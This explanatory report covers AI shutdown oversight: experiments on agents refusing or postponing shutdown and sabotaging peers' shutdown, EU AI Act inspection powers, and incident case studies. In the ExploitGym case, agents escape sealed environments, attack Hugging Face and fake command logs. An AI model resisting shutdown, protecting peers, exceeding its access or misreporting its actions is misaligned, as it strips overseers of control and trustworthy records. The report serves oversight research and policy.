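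A larger experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), has since removed much of the ambiguity. It took records of AI agents working on software tasks, inserted a shutdown order at some point in each, and recorded the agent's next response. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing whether the order came from its trusted operator. The researchers ran 63,000 such tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and a collection of real developers' conversations.

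The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the real conversations. On those conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the order was genuine, so confusion about who had sent the order can't explain them. In one such case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed an order but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

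Doubt about the sender still mattered a lot. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2, including smaller trials without the signature check. The last column covers trials in which the researchers hid an unauthorised stop order in a file or database result that the agent read, so stopping was an error.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped on a hidden, unauthorised order |
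|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A developer that tested only genuine orders with a signature check would have found no failures in Fable, but without the check it failed to stop almost a quarter of the time. Gemini stopped reliably, but it also stopped for most of the unauthorised orders, which an attacker could exploit. In 77% of the failures on the two benchmarks in trials without the signature check, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

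The wording of the order also affected the results. On the real conversations, models failed to comply with 2.4% of orders that cited a production emergency but only 0.3% of notices that the task had been cancelled. Urgency alone doesn't explain the difference, because models failed to comply with only 0.4% of "emergency halt" orders from a human overseer. A company that rehearses with a routine cancellation may be testing the kind of order that models are most likely to obey.

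Four of the seven models never failed on the real conversations in 3,000 tests each, but all 3,000 tests came from the same 50 conversations. If each conversation counts as one independent trial, the models could still fail at least one of the stop orders in up to about 6% of similar conversations, according to the 3/*n* rule for 95% confidence. If all 3,000 tests were independent, the limit would be 0.1% of tests.

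Biyani and colleagues also checked how closely their tests resembled real use. Two other AI models rated how likely each interaction was to be an evaluation. The real conversations used in the tests scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for genuine user sessions, while the benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher. This makes the results on real conversations more credible, though the models under test may detect clues that the judges missed.

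The experiment has other limits. It covers only software work, and it doesn't test whether an agent would try to prevent its operator from giving the order. The researchers blocked any commands the agents tried to run, so an agent's agreement to stop doesn't prove that a running program would have ended.

### When several agents are involved

Tests of a single AI agent may miss behaviour that appears only when agents work together, as they increasingly do. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff in September 2026, tested whether agents from 17 models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. According to Financial Express, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments.

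According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers asked the agents only to explore their environment and gave them no task that a shutdown would have interrupted. Trying to finish a task therefore can't explain the interference, although it can explain the result of the maths experiment. Interference was more common when more agents were involved and when the shutdown seemed more final. It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was unfamiliar. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

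Some findings support the objection that the setting was artificial. Interference almost disappeared when the agents had an unrelated task, and it fell considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine. Agents with nothing else to do may have treated the shutdown as the purpose of the test. But interference rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. This could easily happen at work, for example if an agent's job is to shut down unneeded servers.

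The average across 17 models poorly predicts how any one of them would behave in a particular company. The experiment also doesn't show that models would defeat a well-designed stop in real use, but it gives a reason to test agents in the groups they will work in. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly warns that harmless quirks in one agent might add up to serious failures in a group.

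Other experiments support this. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, adding information about another AI system raised the share of decisions in which a model favoured its own survival from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o, and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models protected other models from shutdown without being told to.

Evidence from real use is thinner. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had not seen this kind of harmful behaviour, which it calls "agentic misalignment", in deployments of its Claude models. It also describes a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases in 180,000 transcripts where AI systems acted against users' intentions or took deceptive or covert action. That is about 0.4%, but the category is much broader than resisting a shutdown, so the figure can't confirm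 or refute the experimental rates.

### How to make a test more informative

An organisation can measure how much advance notice helps by holding some drills without it. If staff at the hospital pause the tool within thirty minutes in all twelve announced drills but in only six of ten unannounced ones, the second result is the better guide to an emergency. A few people have to know about an unannounced drill so they can end it if a real problem occurs. They should also vary the conditions, for instance by disabling the recruiter's login or telling the duty manager not to answer the phone.

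A backup should be tested while the main method is unavailable. The hospital could disable the pause button and check whether staff can still stop the tool through the provider, using a separate phone line and a different person's credentials. If both methods depend on the same login system, the hospital should count them as one method until it has separated them.

For AI agents, the more important safeguard is a stop that works whatever the model does. An order that the model reads and obeys is useful because it lets the agent finish cleanly, but the operator should also be able to end the program, cut off its network access and block a restart from outside. No agent should hold the credentials for these controls or operate them. etailment notes that the multi-agent results matter most where a company has handed monitoring or shutdown to other agents. Perez argues that the power to order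 an emergency shutdown should exist at the infrastructure level and not depend entirely on the company that runs the system, Financial Express reports.

Testers should also record the test conditions with the result. The hospital might record that on a Tuesday afternoon, with no warning to staff, a recruiter stopped version 4.2 of the tool and its outgoing letters in 41 minutes while the network and login system were working. It would also list what the drill left out, such as a night shift, a network outage and a fault affecting every hospital at once. The hospital could then choose its next drill from that list.

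## Inspections by public authorities

A hospital can choose which shutdown drill records to show a customer or a journalist, but it can't lawfully withhold any from an authority with the power to demand them. Officials can also test the shutdown control themselves, visit without warning and order a product off the market. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. But the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so an inspector who tested a hiring tool today could not yet enforce the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement (Article 14) against it.

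### What a national inspector can demand

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 is the EU's general law on checking products after they reach the market. *Article 74* of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, extends it to AI systems and to everyone the Act covers, including deployers such as the hospital, and adds powers specific to AI. The table lists the powers from both laws, from least to most intrusive.

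| Power | What the authority can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and data | Read the technical documentation and test reports, and examine the data used to train and test the system | Only what it needs for its task |
| Remote access | Examine the data through an API or similar tool, or inspect the product from a distance | Security safeguards |
| Testing | Obtain a sample, if necessary under a cover identity, then inspect and reverse-engineer it | It needs a suitable test set-up |
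| Source code | Read the program's code | A reasoned request and two further conditions |
| On-site inspection | Arrive unannounced, enter business premises and collect evidence | National law may require a court's permission |
| Correction or withdrawal | Order the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system | It must first evaluate the system and find a breach |

Under Article 74(13), an authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, but they also favour authorities that already have technical staff, since an office that cannot run a test will struggle to show that testing was not enough. For a stop function, the code matters mostly when a fault is intermittent,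 because otherwise pressing the button is a quicker check.

An unannounced visit can reveal things about human overseers that no document would. For example, an inspector could arrive at a hospital on a Friday afternoon and ask whoever is on duty to pause an AI tool. Remote inspection suits software that runs on a server in another country, but the inspector wouldn't see a recruiter searching for the password needed to pause it.

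The European Commission's *Article 79* page explains how an inspection can lead to withdrawal. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline no more than 15 working days away. If the operator doesn't take adequate action by then, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system on its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

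This is too slow to serve as an emergency stop. The evaluation alone could take weeks, and until it ends, the hospital's recruiters are still the people best placed to pause the hiring tool.

### One stop function, from request to finding

Suppose a nurse complains in February 2028 that the hospital sent her a rejection letter after its recruiters had paused the ranking tool. An authority would have the powers it needs for each step of investigating her complaint.

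1. The inspector asks the software firm for its test reports and user instructions, and the hospital for its logs. The firm's report shows that the ranking stopped after four seconds. The instructions promise that a pause also holds back unsent letters, but the firm's test server had no mail system.
2. The firm provides a copy of the version the hospital uses. The inspector connects a dummy mail server and loads fictional applicants. Before the first trial, the inspector writes down what will count as a pass: the ranking must stop within ten seconds, which is the firm's own limit, and no letter may leave after that.
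3. A recruiter issues the command 20 times while the tool is busy. The ranking always stops within six seconds. In eight trials, letters continue to go out for up to nine minutes, and in all eight the queue held more than 100 letters.
4. The inspector visits the hospital unannounced and asks the recruiter on duty to pause the tool for a test vacancy. The recruiter knows the command, but the account she uses has no permission to issue it.

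The inspector now has a finding against each party. The firm's stop function does not work as the instructions describe, and the hospital has appointed an overseer who cannot stop the system.

The firm would probably object that its AI system did stop within six seconds and that the mail server belongs to the hospital. The inspector's best reply would be to point to the firm's own instructions. Article 14 requires a halt in a "safe state" without defining one, and if the Commission has still not cited an oversight standard by then, the inspector will have little besides those instructions to measure the product against. A firm that had promised less in its manual would be harder to fault, which unfortunately gives firms a reason to promise less.

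After the repair, the inspector should repeat the trials with long queues, again without needing the source code. Twenty trials without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 14%. The firm could automate the trials, so there would be little reason to stop at twenty.

### What the 2026 amendments moved to the AI Office

The AI Office in Brussels will handle some of these cases. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gives it sole charge of systems that a company or group builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

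If the company that supplied the nurse-ranking tool had also trained the underlying model, the AI Office would test the pause command and a national authority would check whether the hospital's recruiters could use it, so each might see only half of the problem. A national authority with well-founded suspicions about the tool can ask the AI Office to take up the case, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

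For these systems, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority and some more detailed ones. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can order a company to give access to its system, explain it, and keep data it might otherwise delete. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge can check that coercive measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

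The power to enter premises applies only within the EU. If a developer's engineers and servers are in California, an order to provide access would be more useful than a visit to its Dublin office.

The AI Office can also close a case by making a company's commitments binding. A commitment to "improve" a stop function would be nearly worthless unless it set a time limit and a test, so that officials could check it later. The Office must publish the company's name and the main content of each decision, so outsiders should be able to judge whether the commitments it accepts are specific enough to check.

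### Powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has separate powers over the models themselves, which it exercises through the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating risks on a European scale. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials cannot enter premises under any of these three articles.

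The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that, for an evaluation, the Commission may demand access to a model's weights, its source code, and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it. This access can match that of the developer's own employees.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise a developer could study the tests and train its next model to pass them. In urgent cases where there appears to be an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

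Evaluators with employee-level access could try some of the checks needed to verify a developer's claim that it can halt every copy of a model, such as comparing its inventory with what is running. But the Act has no requirement for models equivalent to Article 14's stop button. If a halt failed, the Commission would have to argue that the developer had not adequately reduced a systemic risk, which is harder to prove than a missing stop button.

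### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced the step to Euractiv, whose article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* mentions questions about security, safety and copyright. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, describes two sets of requests. One asked about model security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

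The accounts disagree on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives Monday 24 August, which seems more likely.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but according to Mätzler they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules on AI systems, a company may decline a "simple request", although it can still be fined for a false answer. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category for simple requests, and Mondaq interprets the Act as allowing fines for model providers that ignore a request. The requests were therefore probably binding despite their title.

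etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission linked its requests to incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their permitted limits. On 14 October Euronews reported that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). These may well be the August requests, since Virkkunen listed the same subjects.

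Those subjects did not include shutdown. Questions about monitoring are relevant to whether a developer would notice a reason to shut down its model, but a complete and honest reply could leave the Commission with no evidence that the developer can do so.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, presumably in part because they happened during testing, while the Act mainly concerns products on the market. According to Arab48 (2026), Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, and a request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law.

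### How many authorities are ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). By November, 16 states were still late, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian site 72news.ru (2026). Ten of them had made only provisional decisions, and the other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had not chosen an authority.

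That leaves at most 11 states with a settled choice. The two counts measure different things, so they do not show how much progress governments made between March and November. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page warns that the Commission may open infringement proceedings against late states, and Sergey Lagodinsky has asked it to do so.

Estonia shows why a state might be late in setting up an AI oversight framework. The European Commission has pressed it to act, but its digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, expects decisions only after the next parliament convenes. She blames the delay partly on the EU changing the law in the meantime, and would prefer a central European authority (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*).

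The states that have chosen their authorities have done so in very different ways. Cyprus gave all the main roles to its communications commissioner, while Finland divided the work among several existing bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Ireland designated about 15 authorities, Euronews (2025) reported. A sectoral regulator knows its industry, which helps it judge what a safe halt would be in a hospital or a bank. But few of Ireland's authorities are likely to have enough AI cases to occupy a specialist full time.

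Designating an authority does not ensure that it has anyone who can run a test. Article 70 of the Act requires states to give their authorities enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, and to report on staffing and budgets every two years. The next reports are due by August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply. For the AI Office, the 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" and the recitals call for enough permanent technical experts, but neither sets a headcount or a budget. The Office can recover the cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules, but it has to pay its inspectors before it knows whether the company has done so.

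Staffing limits how many systems an authority can inspect. Suppose an authority has four technical inspectors who each work 200 days a year, and an inspection like the one at the hospital takes 25 days of staff time. The authority can complete 32 inspections a year. If its market has 400 high-risk systems, testing each one once would take twelve and a half years, and providers would have updated most of them many times by then. The authority would have to use complaints, incident reports and the EU database to choose which systems to inspect.

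Article 84 requires the Commission to designate facilities that can test AI systems for national authorities and give them technical advice. A shared facility could build the dummy mail server and the set of fictional applicants once for 27 authorities to use. It would help less with unannounced visits, which need someone nearby who speaks the local language.

### Whether officials can keep up with developers

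Sceptics argue that public authorities will never match the expertise of the companies they inspect. Developers pay more, know their own systems and decide what to document. Officials who don't understand a system will ask the wrong questions, and accurate answers to those questions can falsely reassure them.

In New York, state auditors found many more possible violations of the city's hiring law than the city department had. The law and the companies were the same, so the difference lay in how the two offices checked for violations. Even an experienced regulator may rely mainly on documents, as the FCA did in its review of trading firms, and documents can't show that a firm's kill functionality cancels every order.

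How much the gap matters depends on the system. The inspector could test the nurse-ranking tool with a mail server, a clock and a recruiter to issue the command, without knowing how the tool ranks applicants. With a frontier model, an inspector has to find copies that the developer may have overlooked and allow for the possibility that the model recognises a test, and few people outside the developers have experience with either.

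The EU's main answer is to pool its experts. A scientific panel of 60, or about two experts per member state, advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. States may have to pay for this advice. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. When a high-risk system poses a serious risk in two or more countries, authorities can investigate jointly with the AI Office's support.

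The Commission can also appoint outside evaluators, but its own independence rules may leave it with few to choose from. It must consider any contract an expert has had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The groups with the most experience of testing frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, gained much of it by working with developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to weigh independence against competence case by case. It can appoint members of the scientific panel without a separate call for candidates.

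A government can employ its own evaluators, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models largely by agreement with their developers. According to etailment, the European Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. State evaluators don't depend on developers for fees, but those that depend on them for access have reason to stay on good terms with them. The Commission has an advantage over an institute that relies on developers' consent, because it can demand access under Article 92 of the AI Act.

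## Incidents in which oversight existed on paper and failed

Unlike inspections, incident records cover real emergencies. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, has collected reports of harm from AI systems since 2020. Perez believes his study is the first to use the database to examine what stops harmful systems.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, and set aside 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the remaining 1,213, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it had been feasible. Where their answers differed, Perez applied rules he had set before resolving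 the full collection, and he personally decided disputed cases that involved physical harm or autonomous systems.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 | 28% |
| No stop, because nobody had the legal authority to use or require one | 506 | 42% |
| No stop, because the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

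Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, but neither model's final coding nor Perez's listed any incident as impossible to stop even in principle. The 340 cases in the second row are the closest to oversight that existed only on paper, because somebody could have pressed a switch or used a legal power and did not.

Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it, and the courts that heard challenges allowed its use to continue. His examples of missing technology include a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky.

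When a system was stopped, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies issued orders in 58, courts issued them in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32.

The pattern changes for systems that Perez calls agentic, meaning they pursue a goal over several steps with limited supervision. In 35 incidents involving these systems, a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of those the missing element was technology. But 15 of the 30 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents, so the finding is mostly about machines that move. Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of cases, compared with 18% for the least autonomous systems. Only two incidents in the collection involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away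 from a police officer. In the other, xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

### Weak points in the count

The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so, like most incident records, it underrepresents cases that were stopped early. It also overrepresents recent and visible cases, such as deepfakes. The database accepts near misses but doesn't label them consistently, so nobody knows how many it contains.

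Perez's cases in which "something stopped the system" also include at least one where the stop came after the harm. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. Counting this case seems to conflict with his own rule that a withdrawal after a completed harm is not a stop. The share of cases in which a stop came in time to help the victim must be lower than 20%, but the published figures are not detailed enough to calculate it.

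The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. The split between the 340 unused stops and the 632 absent ones is therefore much less certain than the total of 972.

The finding that law was missing more often than technology depends heavily on one coding convention. Perez coded harmful AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Someone else might call the gap technical because platforms have no reliable way to screen such content before publication. Moving 190 cases from legal to technical would make the two categories equal, at 316 each, and informational harms alone account for 236 of the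 legal gaps. Perez's results held when he kept only the incidents on which both models agreed, but that check doesn't test the convention, because both models had instructions to follow it.

A count also cannot explain why someone with a working way to stop a system fails to use it. Three cases with detailed official or first-hand accounts are more helpful, and they lasted very different lengths of time.

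### Tempe: an operator with a brake pedal

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its report on the crash in November 2019.

Oversight of Uber's self-driving Volvo looked simple and strong. An operator sat behind the wheel and could brake or take control at any moment without asking permission, and a camera recorded her. The company had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so the operator was the last safeguard.

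The software gave the operator almost no help. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to limit false alarms, so the operator's warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator had been looking at her phone and braked only after the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

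The brake pedal would have passed any test, but Uber had not established whether operators kept watching the road during long, uneventful shifts. The autumn before the crash, it had made watching the road harder by reducing the crew from two people to one. Managers could review footage from inside the cars, but the NTSB found that they rarely did.

Reviewing a little of that footage could have exposed the problem. If operators looked at their phones for long stretches on one trip in ten, a manager who watched 30 randomly chosen trips would have had about a 96% chance of seeing this at least once. A test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road might have revealed the software fault.

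The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The front-line worker took the criminal blame for an arrangement her employer had designed, which is close to what Ben Green warned about.

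### The Hugging Face attack: alerts without a halt

In July 2026 OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sealed environments without internet access. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

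OpenAI had tested the sealed environment beforehand, and it had a security monitoring tool and on-call staff who could investigate alerts. It also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they did not run on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so the agents with the fewest restrictions also had less monitoring than an ordinary coding assistant.

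The missing monitors mattered because the agents were often open about what they were doing. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued, but nobody was reading such comments at the time.

There were other signs, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on them. The 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

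- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access.
- **27 June.** The security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** The agents had overloaded an internal service the night before. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it, took it offline the same day and rebuilt it. The leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance.
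- **7–8 July.** OpenAI restarted the evaluations, and within a day agents were back on the internet.
- **11–13 July.** The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't notice.
- **19 July.** The security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had gained further control over OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

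OpenAI began the halt 5 hours and 34 minutes after the July alert, but this was eight and a half days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems and 22 days after the June alert. A drill that measured only the time from an alert to a command would have missed most of the delay.

The halt was also incomplete at first. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that everything running on the main model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found that another version from the same family, which a complete inventory would have listed, was still in light use, and they shut it down too.

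### Who noticed, and what ended the attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but didn't know whose agents were responsible. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's monitoring uses a language model to separate significant security signals from routine ones, and a combination of several signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and responded to the attack earlier that week (*Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face, 2026). The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

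It is less clear what ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face's defences probably helped, but some agents may have reached the end of their allotted run. Someone recording this case in a database would have to decide whether it counts as a successful stop.

At OpenAI, the staff who investigated the June alert found the right evaluation and even the message board, but no rule made this a reason to stop. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour requires escalation, who may halt a run and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

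This is a considerable improvement, because doubt now leads to a pause. The alarm in June was genuine and the staff knew its source, so the 30-minute rule would have changed the outcome only if OpenAI had graded the alert as one of the most severe.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's developers had not seen. Even with an earlier page, people would still have had to decide whether to stop the agents.

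Some simple checks could have revealed the gaps beforehand. An auditor could have compared a list of running evaluations with a list of those the reasoning monitors covered. A night-time drill with a simulated alert like the one in June would have shown whether the on-call staff knew when to halt a run. Reviewing the tasks would also have helped. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from that group. Testing the sealed environment was less useful, because the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about.

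### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the AI auditor, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies. That period ended six days before the alert that led to the halt. The account of who saw which alert, and how quickly they responded, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

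The three investigators had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

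METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redacting the published report, though they stand by their conclusions. Rif Saurous of METR had already described this kind of pressure in general terms to the California Senate.

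In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents at some points made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. All the examples were small, but they bear directly on the use of logs as evidence. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI and the investigators examined the same records.

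### Robodebt: reversals that stopped nothing

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Starting in 2015, software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The software would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and treat them as having hidden that amount each fortnight they truthfully reported no income.

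Before Robodebt, officials did more to check such discrepancies with employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the discrepancies themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023.

On paper, Robodebt had more overseers than either of the other systems. Government lawyers could advise against it, a tribunal could cancel debts, an ombudsman could investigate complaints, and courts could rule on whether the method was lawful. In late 2014, before the scheme began, the lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the existing law, but the government went ahead without changing the law.

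From early 2017 some tribunal members also found that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept using the method and did not appeal to a court, where a loss would have set a wider precedent. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. The ombudsman's report that year criticised how the government ran the scheme but did not settle whether it was legal.

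A person who won at the tribunal escaped their own debt, but the software kept producing debts for everyone else. Article 14 of the EU AI Act distinguishes overriding one output from interrupting the system, and the tribunal could only override individual outputs. Ministers and senior officials had the power to halt the scheme, but they had defended it publicly and were counting on the money it would recover.

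The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, more than two and a half years after the first tribunal decisions. On 27 November the Federal Court set aside the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato. Perez classifies this as a stop by a court, although he notes that the government had already stopped using the method. Amato's lawsuit probably helped force the government to stop. In 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

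Officials could have found the error by obtaining the payslips for 200 proposed debts and recalculating each one. This would not have required understanding complicated software, because the fault was visible in the arithmetic. But more checks might not have prevented the harm, since the government already had legal advice against the method and did not act on it. An inspector who finds an unfavourable review in a file should therefore also ask who received it and what they did next.

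### Where each chain broke

| | Tempe | OpenAI's agents | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight on paper | An operator with a brake | A sealed environment, alerts and on-call staff | Lawyers, a tribunal, an ombudsman and courts |
| What the overseers could see | The road, but no timely warning from the software | Separate signs that nobody put together | Individual wrong debts and legal advice |
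| Who could stop it | The operator | OpenAI's responders | Ministers and senior officials |
| Delay | No braking in the 5.6 seconds before impact | 22 days after the June alert | More than two and a half years after the first tribunal decisions |
| Where the chain broke | The operator wasn't watching | Staff saw a warning but did not treat it as a reason to stop | People with authority kept the system running |
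| A revealing check | Watching footage from inside the cars | Comparing running evaluations with monitored ones | Recalculating a sample of debts |

In all three cases, someone had the means and authority to stop the system before most of the harm occurred. A certificate confirming that a stop mechanism existed would have been accurate in each case but would have given no warning of the failure.

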